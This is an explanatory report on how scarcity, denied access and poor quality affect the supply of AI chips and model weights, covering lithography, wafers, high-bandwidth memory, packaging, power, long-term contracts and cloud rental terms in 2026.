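# Bottlenecks in the Supply of AI Compute and Model Weights, and the Controls on Access to Them

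## What are AI compute and model weights, and how can their supply fail?

AI compute is the processing capacity that organisations use to train and run artificial intelligence models, whether they own the machines or rent them. Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights, the model's code and enough hardware can run the model. Advanced AI needs both compute and weights. Few organisations can produce either, so nearly all others, including hospitals and defence ministries, depend on someone else's chips, models or both. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite a figure that the United States and China together account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

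### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Most AI arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. The multiplications mostly do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do far more of them at once than a laptop's ordinary processor can. The chip also has to fetch the numbers quickly enough to keep those units busy, so makers put stacks of very fast memory beside the processor.

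Training sets a model's weights, which start out close to random. The developer feeds the model examples, software measures how far each prediction is from the right answer, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This repeats for billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

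Inference is the use of a model after training. The weights stay fixed while the model processes the user's text and produces an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one, and three English words make about four tokens). Running a single copy takes far less hardware than training did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that it takes perhaps a few dozen chips. But every question requires more computation, and a popular service needs thousands of chips. The same paper cites industry estimates that inference makes up 60 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work. Those estimates are about five years old and cover every kind of machine learning, so they are a weak guide to today's split between training and inference. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute per question because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

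A buyer who only wants to run an existing model can often manage with tens of chips, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands, all available at the same time and wired together.

### The size of a model: Kimi K3

The weights themselves are a very long list of numbers in a file. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a system that this Chinese company released for download in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers) in a format that spends four bits on each. So:

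2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or about 1.4 terabytes

The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The four-bit format, MXFP4, also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) gives the resulting size as 4.25 bits per weight, which raises the total to 1.49 terabytes. The remaining 0.07 terabytes probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision.

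Either way, the file fits on an external drive from an electronics shop, but running K3 takes much more hardware. The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the next token may need a different set, so for normal service all of them have to be in the accelerators' memory. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips hold 1,280 gigabytes in total, according to the definitions in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). K3 would need eighteen H100s to hold the calculated 1.4 terabytes and twenty to hold the real file, not counting memory for the text that users send. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the H100 as a baseline but notes that it is near the end of its life. Compression reduces the memory needed, but QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a third-party copy that compresses most of the weights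 to 2.5 bits, still needs a server with eight H200s, a later Nvidia chip with more memory.

### Chips run out, files copy

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that compute is both. While a job runs on a chip, no other job can use the capacity it takes up. Services can process many users' questions in one batch, which uses chips more efficiently, but each chip's capacity is still limited. The holder can also cut off anyone's access, and a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the owner notices.

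New capacity also comes slowly. A chip takes months to make, and the same paper reported in early 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders. That wait includes time in the queue as well as manufacturing, so it reflects demand at the time more than how fast a factory can work.

Nearly all the cost of model weights comes before the first copy exists. RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those sums cover only part of what goes into the weights, which also depend on data and years of research. Making another copy takes only a file transfer. According to RAND, someone who has a copy can use the model with just enough compute for inference and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit.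 The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and sells only the use of the model, so it can exclude others from using it for as long as the weights stay secret. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them. The size of the weights gives a closed model some protection, since RAND expects a thief moving terabytes out of a network to be easier to spot than one moving a page of design notes. But a single leaked copy of the weights can supply everyone, whereas a government can still control later shipments of chips after some have evaded its controls.

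### Ways to obtain each good

| Way | Compute | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Order chips or whole servers | Pay for a licensed copy, or buy the company that trained the model |
| Rent | Hire time on a cloud provider's chips | Pay per use for a closed model; the weights stay with the developer |
| Build | Design a chip, which somebody still has to manufacture | Train a model |
| Partner | Share a cluster with other institutions or states | Train one jointly, or negotiate guaranteed access |
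| Download | Not possible | Take an open-weight file |
| Copy without leave | Not possible; a thief can only take or hijack existing chips | Steal the file, or imitate the model by training another on its outputs |

Renting is the more common way to get compute, but many buyers have to rent it abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries and GPUs on offer in 30 of them. Gomes sees downloading model weights as a partial way round this, because somebody else has already paid for the training. It is only partial because most of the buyers he has in mind would be running models much smaller than K3 on conventional servers.

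Imitation, which engineers call distillation, needs a stronger model to learn from. It can therefore spread existing abilities but cannot by itself advance the frontier of AI capabilities, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

### Scarcity, denied access and poor quality

Scarcity is a supply failure in which too little of the good exists, so someone goes without it no matter what the rules are. A failure counts as scarcity if producing more would fix it.

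Denied access means that the good exists but price, contract, the supplier or a government keeps it from the buyer. The test is whether permission or a better contract would fix the problem. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, and extra chips would not have restored access.

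Supply fails through poor quality when the buyer obtains the good but cannot use it because it is too weak, too unreliable or has been tampered with. A better or verified product would fix this. Compression is a mild example. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted of an earlier Kimi model that heavy compression can lower the accuracy of reasoning systems, though Moonshot said it had trained the model to handle compression.

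In a shortage, these tests can mislead if they are applied to one buyer at a time. Permission would solve any single buyer's problem, but only by pushing another buyer down the queue. To test for a production limit, we therefore have to ask whether somebody else would go without if this buyer got its chips. The price test also has to cover all buyers, because when chips are short the price rises until some buyers give up. Each of them faces a price it cannot pay, but the problem for the market as a whole is scarcity.

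One file of model weights can be copied for everyone, so weights cannot be scarce the way chips are. They can still be missing if nobody has trained a decent model for, say, a language with few speakers. When the developer of a closed model caps how much its customers may use, the cause may well be a shortage of the chips that run it.

Different failures in the supply of AI compute can look the same to outsiders. Suppose a regional health authority wants to run K3 on its own machines because patient records may not leave the country. It downloads the weights without trouble and orders three servers, each with eight accelerators that have 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, for delivery in June. In June there is no service, and newspapers are reporting a chip shortage. Perhaps the manufacturer has sold everything it can make. Perhaps the servers are in a warehouse while a foreign government considers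 the export licence, or while the distributor gives priority to customers who paid in advance. Or perhaps they arrived in May but crash under load because a dealer sold worn-out boards as new. The authority's staff could find out which it was, but depending on the cause they would need the supplier's allocation, the licence file or the test logs.

One failure can also hide another. Suppose the shortage is real and the waiting list is eighteen months long. Nobody applies for a licence, so nobody learns that it would be refused. When new factories clear the list, the application is refused, and the extra production hasn't helped this buyer. Now suppose the authority negotiates a licence for two servers instead of three. Their sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for K3, so the engineers install a copy compressed to 2.5 bits per weight, which does run. If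 its summaries of patient files are slightly worse, the doctors will probably blame the model, when the cause is the licence's limit on servers.

### Bottlenecks as levers

Whoever controls a bottleneck can use it to put pressure on the buyers who depend on it. The standard account of this is Farrell and Newman (2019). *Weaponized Interdependence* argues that traffic in global economic networks ends up flowing through a few hubs, because businesses want scale and low transaction costs and newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. Nobody set up these hubs as tools of statecraft, but a state with authority over one can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or limit or penalise other people's use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

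They distinguish this from the power of a large home market and from one country's simple dependence on another for some good. A hub gives a state reach over foreign firms, even those with no presence on its soil. To use that reach, the state also needs domestic institutions that allow it to give the order. In the cases they study, the United States and its allies could both monitor banks and cut them off through SWIFT, the financial messaging service. On the internet, the United States could collect information but had no institutions for shutting other countries out. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it provides, which a state can gain by threatening to close the hub without actually closing it.

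Farrell and Newman did not have AI models in mind, and they doubt that their argument covers ordinary commodities with many suppliers. That doubt does not apply to advanced chips, because one company manufactures the large majority of them. Woodward and Rogoyski think the argument also fits frontier AI, though they grant that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, rather than a network. That seems right for closed models, whose providers can see what customers ask and cut off their access. It does not hold for weights that are already public, because a buyer with a copy on disk can use it without going through a hub. Anyone who wants leverage over that use has to get it through the chips needed to run the model.

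The power to cut off a supply can also weaken before anyone uses it, because others build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski cite satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny the GPS signal was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

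## Which inputs limit how much AI compute can be built?

A country that wanted its own alternative to imported AI chips would have to reproduce several industries. A factory, most likely in Taiwan, makes an accelerator's processor using a lithography machine from one Dutch company, and one of three firms supplies the memory. The finished accelerator then needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. A shortage at any of these steps limits how many accelerators the world can use, and the most limiting step has changed since 2025.

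### From lithography machine to powered rack

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon discs called wafers by shining patterned light onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent for 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028, to about 110. By October it expected to fall short of demand in both years even with these increases, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). ASML broke ground on a large new site in September and does not expect to complete the first phase until 2029.

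ASML's EUV machines cost roughly €240 million each, based on the 17 sales worth €4.1 billion in the third quarter reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Memory makers accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue that quarter, so they and processor makers are queuing for machines from the same supplier.

The supply of advanced wafers also limits how much AI compute can be built. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, has about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced production. Samsung and Intel are its only serious rivals. Each generation of manufacturing technology has a name such as "3-nanometre", which no longer measures any part of a transistor. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026),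 chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new generation, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. Adding capacity for an existing generation is faster, but TSMC must still construct a dust-free building before it can install any machines. When an analyst on the July call asked whether demand exceeded supply by 30 to 50 per cent or by more, Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big".

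Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processor. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung held 83 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron held 18 per cent (rounded figures from Gray, *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*). A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to open, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts estimate that HBM supply will cover about 60 per cent of demand by the end of 2027, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. The article says makers need to raise output by 12 per cent a year to close the gap and will probably manage 7.5 per cent. Two years of 12 per cent growth would raise output by only about a quarter, too little to close that gap, so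 the growth figures probably describe memory as a whole.

HBM also takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory (DRAM), according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Part of each HBM chip stores no data because it is taken up by the vertical wires that run through the stack and by a much wider connection to the processor. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can spoil all the others. If each of twelve layers survives assembly 99 times in 100, only about 89 per cent of the stacks work (0.99 to the twelfth power). Makers also struggle to get acceptable yields from the newest generation, HBM4, at the speed Nvidia and other customers want, about 11 gigabits per second through each connection. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio of HBM's wafer area per bit to ordinary memory's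 to approach four with HBM4. The brokerage KB Securities still puts it at about three for HBM4, according to Kim (2026), in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the chips sit side by side on a slice of silicon whose very fine wiring carries far more data between them than an ordinary circuit board could. TSMC does most of this work. Chiam and colleagues list the packaging firms ASE and Amkor as subcontractors, and say that Google and Amazon have begun to use EMIB, a competing method owned by Intel. Packaging lines are the quickest part of the silicon supply chain to expand. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of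 2025.

The last step, the data centre and its electricity, has no dominant supplier. Many companies can build the hall, and in most places the local grid operator decides when it gets power. A recent Nvidia accelerator, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws about two kilowatts, so a million of them need about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. A hall often takes a year or two to build. The grid connection can take much longer where many large users have already applied, which is why some developers generate their own power on site. This step also depends on power-management chips, which TSMC makes on decades-old processes. Wei told analysts in July that these chips were definitely in shortage because AI data centres need so many of them.

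### How the scarcest input sets the output

The scarcest input limits the number of working accelerators, because spare processors cannot make up for missing memory. Suppose one accelerator needs two processor dies (the chips cut from a wafer), eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), one place on a packaging line and two kilowatts of power. The quantities below are invented.

| Input | Supply in one year | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
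|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 2 million | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| HBM stacks | 7.2 million | 8 | 900,000 |
| Packaging places | 700,000 | 1 | 700,000 |
| New power capacity | 2.2 million kilowatts | 2 kilowatts | 1,100,000 |

If packaging limits world output to 700,000 accelerators and the packaging firm doubles its capacity to 1.4 million, output rises only to 900,000, because the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out. The other 500,000 units of packaging capacity go unused. If the memory makers then expand production by a third, to 9.6 million stacks, they can supply 1.2 million accelerators, but there are only enough dies for 1 million. If the wafer plant also doubles its output, electricity limits the total to 1.1 million.

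The limiting input can also change while every supplier's capacity stays the same. In the earlier case of 9.6 million HBM stacks, output was a million accelerators. If the next model of accelerator needs twelve stacks instead of eight, the same memory is enough for only 800,000, and HBM is the limit again. Each of those accelerators would be more powerful, so the total amount of compute need not fall. Something like this is happening. Nvidia's newest accelerators carry 50 per cent more HBM than the original Blackwell generation, and Chiam and colleagues expect the following version, Rubin Ultra, to carry about four times as much as those.

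Chip designers have some flexibility that the table omits. They can ship a chip with less memory, stay on an older process or use another firm's packaging, though these choices usually reduce performance or cause delays.

### From packaging in 2025 to wafers in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90 per cent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers (the 3- to 5-nanometre generations). It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

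The researchers first estimated each company's chip sales from financial filings and analysts' reports. They combined these figures with each chip's specifications (die size, share of good dies per wafer, memory capacity and so on) to estimate the wafers, packaging and HBM used, then divided by world supply. A processor die leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before, so they shifted the supply figures to match. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so they repeated the calculation many times, drawing each one at random from a plausible range, and reported the median result.

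The three percentages measure slightly different things. For packaging, the denominator is capacity, about 600,000 wafers, so a share above 90 per cent means that the lines were nearly full. TSMC does not publish its capacity, however, and Epoch AI took the figure from trade sources. For HBM, the denominator is the value of the market, which Epoch AI based on Micron's figures. That share reflects who bought the memory, and it would be high even if supply were plentiful, because hardly anyone outside AI needs HBM. The logic figure is the most informative. Twelve per cent of roughly 3.3 million wafers is about 400,000, so in principle TSMC could have doubled the supply of AI processors by taking another 400,000 wafers from phones and laptops, but it had no reason to do so while it could not package the extra processors.

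By March 2026 much of that slack had gone. Chiam and colleagues describe most of the main accelerator families moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in the same year, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. Nvidia's new central processors and several kinds of networking chip moved too, joining phone chips from Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. In their model, AI takes just under 60 per cent of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They expected the plants to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for about two years, mostly because TSMC lacked finished cleanroom space for more machines. TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

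Epoch AI's 12 per cent and SemiAnalysis's 60 per cent are not directly comparable, so they do not show that AI's use of wafers grew fivefold in a year. Epoch AI counts only accelerators from four designers and compares them with three generations of wafers. SemiAnalysis also counts AI processors and networking chips, and looks at only one generation. Part of the jump comes from accelerators moving from older lines with more spare capacity to a crowded new one.

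SemiAnalysis also thought that packaging was easing. Chiam and colleagues argued that TSMC plans CoWoS capacity around its wafer supply, since extra packaging is useless without processors to package. Four months later Wei told investors that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about Intel's competing method, which it suited him to welcome as a help to TSMC's much larger wafer business. But he said it twice, and added that testing machines were also in short supply. Both accounts are probably roughly right. If a company sizes its packaging to match its wafer supply, the two limits will be close, and a small error in either forecast will determine which one customers reach first.

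Memory was short in both years. Based on Chiam and colleagues' figures for possible cuts in consumer demand, HBM makes up roughly 9 per cent of the DRAM bits demanded worldwide in 2026. Because HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, it would take about 22 per cent of the wafers. Each extra bit of HBM therefore displaces three bits of ordinary memory. Ordinary memory is now so expensive that makers earn about as much on it as on HBM, or more, so buyers who want more HBM will probably have to outbid phone and laptop makers.

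### What the makers said in October 2026

On 15 October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent and left its investment budget at $60–64 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Its finance chief promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet customers' demand, a more reassuring message than the one in July. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large (United Daily News, *TSMC: No Ceiling on Profitability*, 2026, in Chinese).

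SK Hynix warned on 28 October that the memory shortage could last through 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter, a margin of about 80 per cent. Earlier that month, Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780 per cent higher than a year before, but its shares fell because investors had hoped for more, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

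All these companies gain when customers expect a long shortage, because a buyer who believes memory will be short until 2030 accepts a higher price and signs a longer contract. In the same analysis that forecast the tightest memory supply in history, KB Securities said Samsung and SK Hynix shares should be worth far more. Its estimate that the two makers held less than ten days of inventory is more useful than its forecast, because outsiders can later check inventory levels.

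Profits are stronger evidence of a shortage than forecasts are. A memory maker cannot keep a profit margin of 80 per cent unless its buyers have no alternative. But a lower margin doesn't prove that supply is sufficient. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 per cent, and Wei has said that he will not suddenly multiply prices, because his customers could not survive it. A company that holds its prices down in a shortage has to choose which customers to supply, so TSMC's shortage is more visible in its waiting list than in its profits.

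### Silicon or electricity?

Chiam and colleagues argue that by March 2026 the large cloud companies would have spent even more on AI compute if they could have got the chips. They disagree with the many people in the industry who think electricity is the real limit, though they accept that power and packaging held up the build-out in earlier years and still list data centres and power among the major constraints. As evidence, they cite the rental price of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which was still rising although the chips were almost two generations old. They had also asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster and found that none had capacity left.

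That shows that compute was scarce, but not why. A Hopper chip already running in a powered rack gains just as much value from a shortage of new buildings and grid connections as from a shortage of new chips. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether finished chips are sitting in warehouses because there is nowhere to plug them in.

TSMC has a strong interest in knowing whether its chips are being used, because customers with unused chips stop ordering. Wei said in July that the company was checking its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure of this. By October it had sent teams to the United States to look at construction and power supply, and they found that the cloud companies were ready, according to United Daily News (2026), in *TSMC Earnings Call*. This is the most direct evidence that chips, rather than power or data centres, are the limit,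 but it comes from a company that sells chips. The teams also presumably visited TSMC's largest customers, which are better at securing power than most.

The evidence for electricity as the limit is mostly indirect. On TSMC's July call, a JPMorgan analyst mentioned a lot of talk about delayed data centres and the availability of power. Ganglani reports that investors had marked down SK Hynix and other AI shares partly because of continued bottlenecks in data-centre construction. If those investors are right, unused chips should start to pile up. A count of idle accelerators would settle most of the argument, but nobody on either side has published one.

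The two views are also more compatible than they seem, because chips can be shipped to places that have power, whereas grid connections can't be moved. If a developer in a crowded region has to wait years for electricity, as may happen, its accelerators will go to someone in Texas or the Gulf who has power ready. Although that developer is short of power, chip production still limits the world's total compute as long as every new chip can be powered somewhere. On the evidence so far, that was the situation in late 2026. It could change quickly, because the chips from the wafer plants TSMC is now building will all need power at about the same time.

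### How soon the remedies add supply

Most ways to produce more take years. The dates below for TSMC's new plants come from *Eight Key Points from TSMC's Earnings Call* (United Daily News, 2026), and the SK Hynix date comes from CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

| Measure | Limit it relieves | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient software | Compute in general | Weeks or months |
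| Moving wafers from phones to AI | Processors | About four months |
| Upgrading installed EUV machines | Processors and memory | Before ASML's new site opens |
| TSMC's second Arizona plant | Processors | Third quarter of 2027 |
| SK Hynix's new plants in the US and South Korea | Memory | Late 2027 or after |
| TSMC's additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan | Processors | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC's second plant in Japan | Processors | 2028 |
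| First phase of ASML's new site | EUV machines | 2029, plus time to install them |

None of the new plants on this list will add to the chip supply before autumn 2027, so any increase until then has to come from existing factories. TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and moving some production steps between plants.

Existing factories can also supply more chips to AI firms by supplying fewer to other customers, though this doesn't increase the total number of chips. Higher memory prices are making phones more expensive, so people buy fewer of them, and the factories can offer the freed capacity to AI firms. In memory, the gain is modest. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent fall in consumer shipments would free about 3 per cent of the world's DRAM, and that a 25 per cent fall would free 7 per cent, equal in bits to nearly 80 per cent of the year's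 HBM demand. But HBM needs more wafer area per bit, so the freed capacity would produce only about a third as many bits of HBM.

Factory subsidies do less to ease this shortage than their size suggests, because the chipmakers already have enough money. TSMC held about $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won this year and to return 100 trillion to its shareholders, much of it from one-off gains on another investment. These companies lack finished buildings, machines and time, and a subsidy received in 2026 cannot get a new plant open that year. Wei said in July that government money was welcome but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more.

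Subsidies can change where a company builds. SK Hynix's American plans, for example, have some support from the CHIPS Act, the US subsidy law for chip factories. Relocating a plant may be worth paying for if a government fears a blockade of Taiwan, but it doesn't increase world output. Public money might increase output by persuading a cautious memory maker to build more than it would risk on its own.

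Faster grid permits help only when permits are what is holding projects up. If a site still lacks transformers, or the region lacks generating capacity, the project will have to wait for those even after it gets a permit. While chip supply limits how much compute can be built worldwide, a new grid connection in one country mostly affects where accelerators are installed. That may be reason enough for a national government to speed up permits. It also makes sense to start early, since a connection that takes several years has to be under way before power becomes the limit.

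Software is the only remedy that works on chips already in place. For example, Kimi K3's four-bit format lets it run on eighteen H100s, whereas it would need seventy at 16 bits per weight, which was once usual. Every user of the model benefits as soon as they install it.

But when each answer costs less, people also ask more questions. Wei argued in October that the spread of open models increases demand for advanced chips by making AI more efficient and easier to adopt. He has an interest in saying so, but demand often does rise when something useful gets cheaper. Better software lets a fixed number of chips serve more people, but it probably won't shorten the wait for chips.

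### The risk of building too much

In past memory cycles, rising prices led every maker to build new plants, the plants opened within a year or two of one another, and prices collapsed. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors were asking in July whether record spending on data centres would end the same way. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raises the risk of future overcapacity. A later glut would be consistent with the evidence of a shortage in 2026, because companies order plants based on current prices, and most of the plants in the table above open in 2027 or 2028, when demand may have changed.

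Demand may be weaker than customers' orders indicate. Wei told investors that he believes each customer is truthful about what it will need, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because each plans to win users and they cannot all win the same ones. TSMC therefore discounts its customers' forecasts when it plans capacity. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but admitted that he did not know whether it would dip before then.

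A dip in demand is more dangerous for chipmakers when they have few buyers. Data centres will take roughly 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026, according to CSIS, and SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will take 86 per cent of 3-nanometre wafers in 2027. As chipmakers move capacity from phones to AI, they have fewer other customers to fall back on. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times said that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed down, whether because borrowing became expensive or because AI laboratories held back new models over safety, as some people were urging them to do.

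Nervous investors have already sold off shares more than once. The South Korean stock market lost nearly $1.1 trillion in value between 22 June and 16 July, by Gray's account, and SK Hynix's shares fell 38 per cent. In late October, on the day the company reported the highest profit in its history, its shares were still just over 50 per cent below their peak. Share prices affect what companies are willing to build, even though they are a poor guide to how many chips the world will need in 2028. SK Hynix has passed part of the risk to its customers by signing long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

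The case for more capacity holds even if the makers' forecasts prove wrong. A glut would hurt shareholders and South Korea, whose central bank thinks exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if the big American technology companies cut back. It could also leave a government with a subsidised factory that nobody needs for a few years. But a hospital or university that cannot get accelerators in 2026 could then buy them cheaply, at least until the makers stopped building and the next shortage began.

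## Who gets AI chips when demand exceeds supply?

When there are too few AI chips, suppliers decide who gets them based only partly on price. They favour buyers who pay in advance, commit for years and order thousands of chips. A university that could afford the going hourly rate may still get no access.

### Memory sold years ahead

As of October 2026, fourteen customers had signed for more than half of SK Hynix's 2027 and 2028 capacity, up from ten customers a quarter earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The company says demand for high-bandwidth memory is double what it can supply, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). SK Hynix also calls its memory "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation, so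 the figure for signed capacity is firmer.

Samsung has long-term contracts with ten customers and is in talks with ten more. It wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity by 2030, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) cites an estimate by KB Securities that Samsung has sold almost 80 per cent of its 2027 memory output, roughly 70 per cent of it in five-year contracts. If that means 70 per cent of the output already sold, five-year contracts cover about 56 per cent of the total, and Samsung may already be close to its target.

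The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage* reports that both companies usually ask for five-year contracts. Samsung reviews its contracts annually and can extend them by a year each time, so they could continue indefinitely. Customers pay large deposits, and some of Samsung's also accept a minimum price, which protects the company if the market falls. SK Hynix's prices follow the market, so its customers have secured a supply of memory without fixing its price. They have also committed to buying the memory even if they turn out to need less.

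An analyst quoted by The Korea Herald expects customers to honour these contracts in a downturn, because anyone who walked away would get worse terms in the next shortage. That is plausible for a large cloud company with plenty of cash, but less certain for a customer that has run out of money. The contracts signed in 2026 have not yet been through a downturn.

Long contracts also shift the risk of a production problem onto buyers without them. Suppose a memory maker plans to produce 100 units and has promised 55 to long-term customers. If a fault cuts output to 90 and those customers still get their 55, the others get 35 instead of 45. A 10 per cent fall in output therefore cuts their supply by 22 per cent. Clubic, a French technology site, makes the same point about PC and phone makers, who have to absorb more of the fluctuations once a few large customers have reserved the capacity.

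TSMC's customers compete for wafers in a similar way. Chiam and colleagues call the company a "kingmaker" because its choices decide which chip designers can grow. In 2026 it put AI customers ahead of phone makers. AI processors are larger and need more complicated packaging, so each one brings in more money, and AI accounts for most of TSMC's growth. Model developers' long commitments to buy compute also give TSMC reason to expect orders for several years, an assurance that start-ups renting by the month don't provide.

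### Minimum orders, long leases and deposits

Most organisations that cannot buy accelerators rent them from a cloud company. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then many buyers could not get a contract at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 Hopper chips, half the providers it asked had sold out, and most had no contracts about to expire. This was partly because model developers kept renewing the leases on their old chips while they waited for huge new clusters, so those chips never came back onto the market.

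Cloud providers usually fix their hourly rates for long periods and let chips run out during a shortage, so a researcher may see an affordable price on a provider's website for chips that nobody can rent.

Providers began to raise prices more sharply later in the year. CoreWeave, a large American cloud company specialising in AI, raised its prices by 25 per cent in July and another 10 per cent later in the quarter, a combined 37.5 per cent, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Estimates for the whole market vary widely by chip. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents had risen 160 per cent since January but H100 rents only 35 per cent. Those figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and so has an interest in people believing that demand is strong.

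Large minimum orders exclude small buyers even when they can pay. In April 2026 Microsoft required customers who wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026), a Brazilian report. At the short-term rate of $4.08 an hour that The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) gives for that month, the bill would be about $36 million:

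1,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $4.08 = $35.7 million

The health authority that wanted to run Kimi K3 needed about twenty H100s, which would cost $412,000 a year at $2.35 an hour each. It had no use for the other 980 chips and could not pay for them. Microsoft also gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spend the most on its cloud, and could withdraw access from customers who left their servers idle for a few hours.

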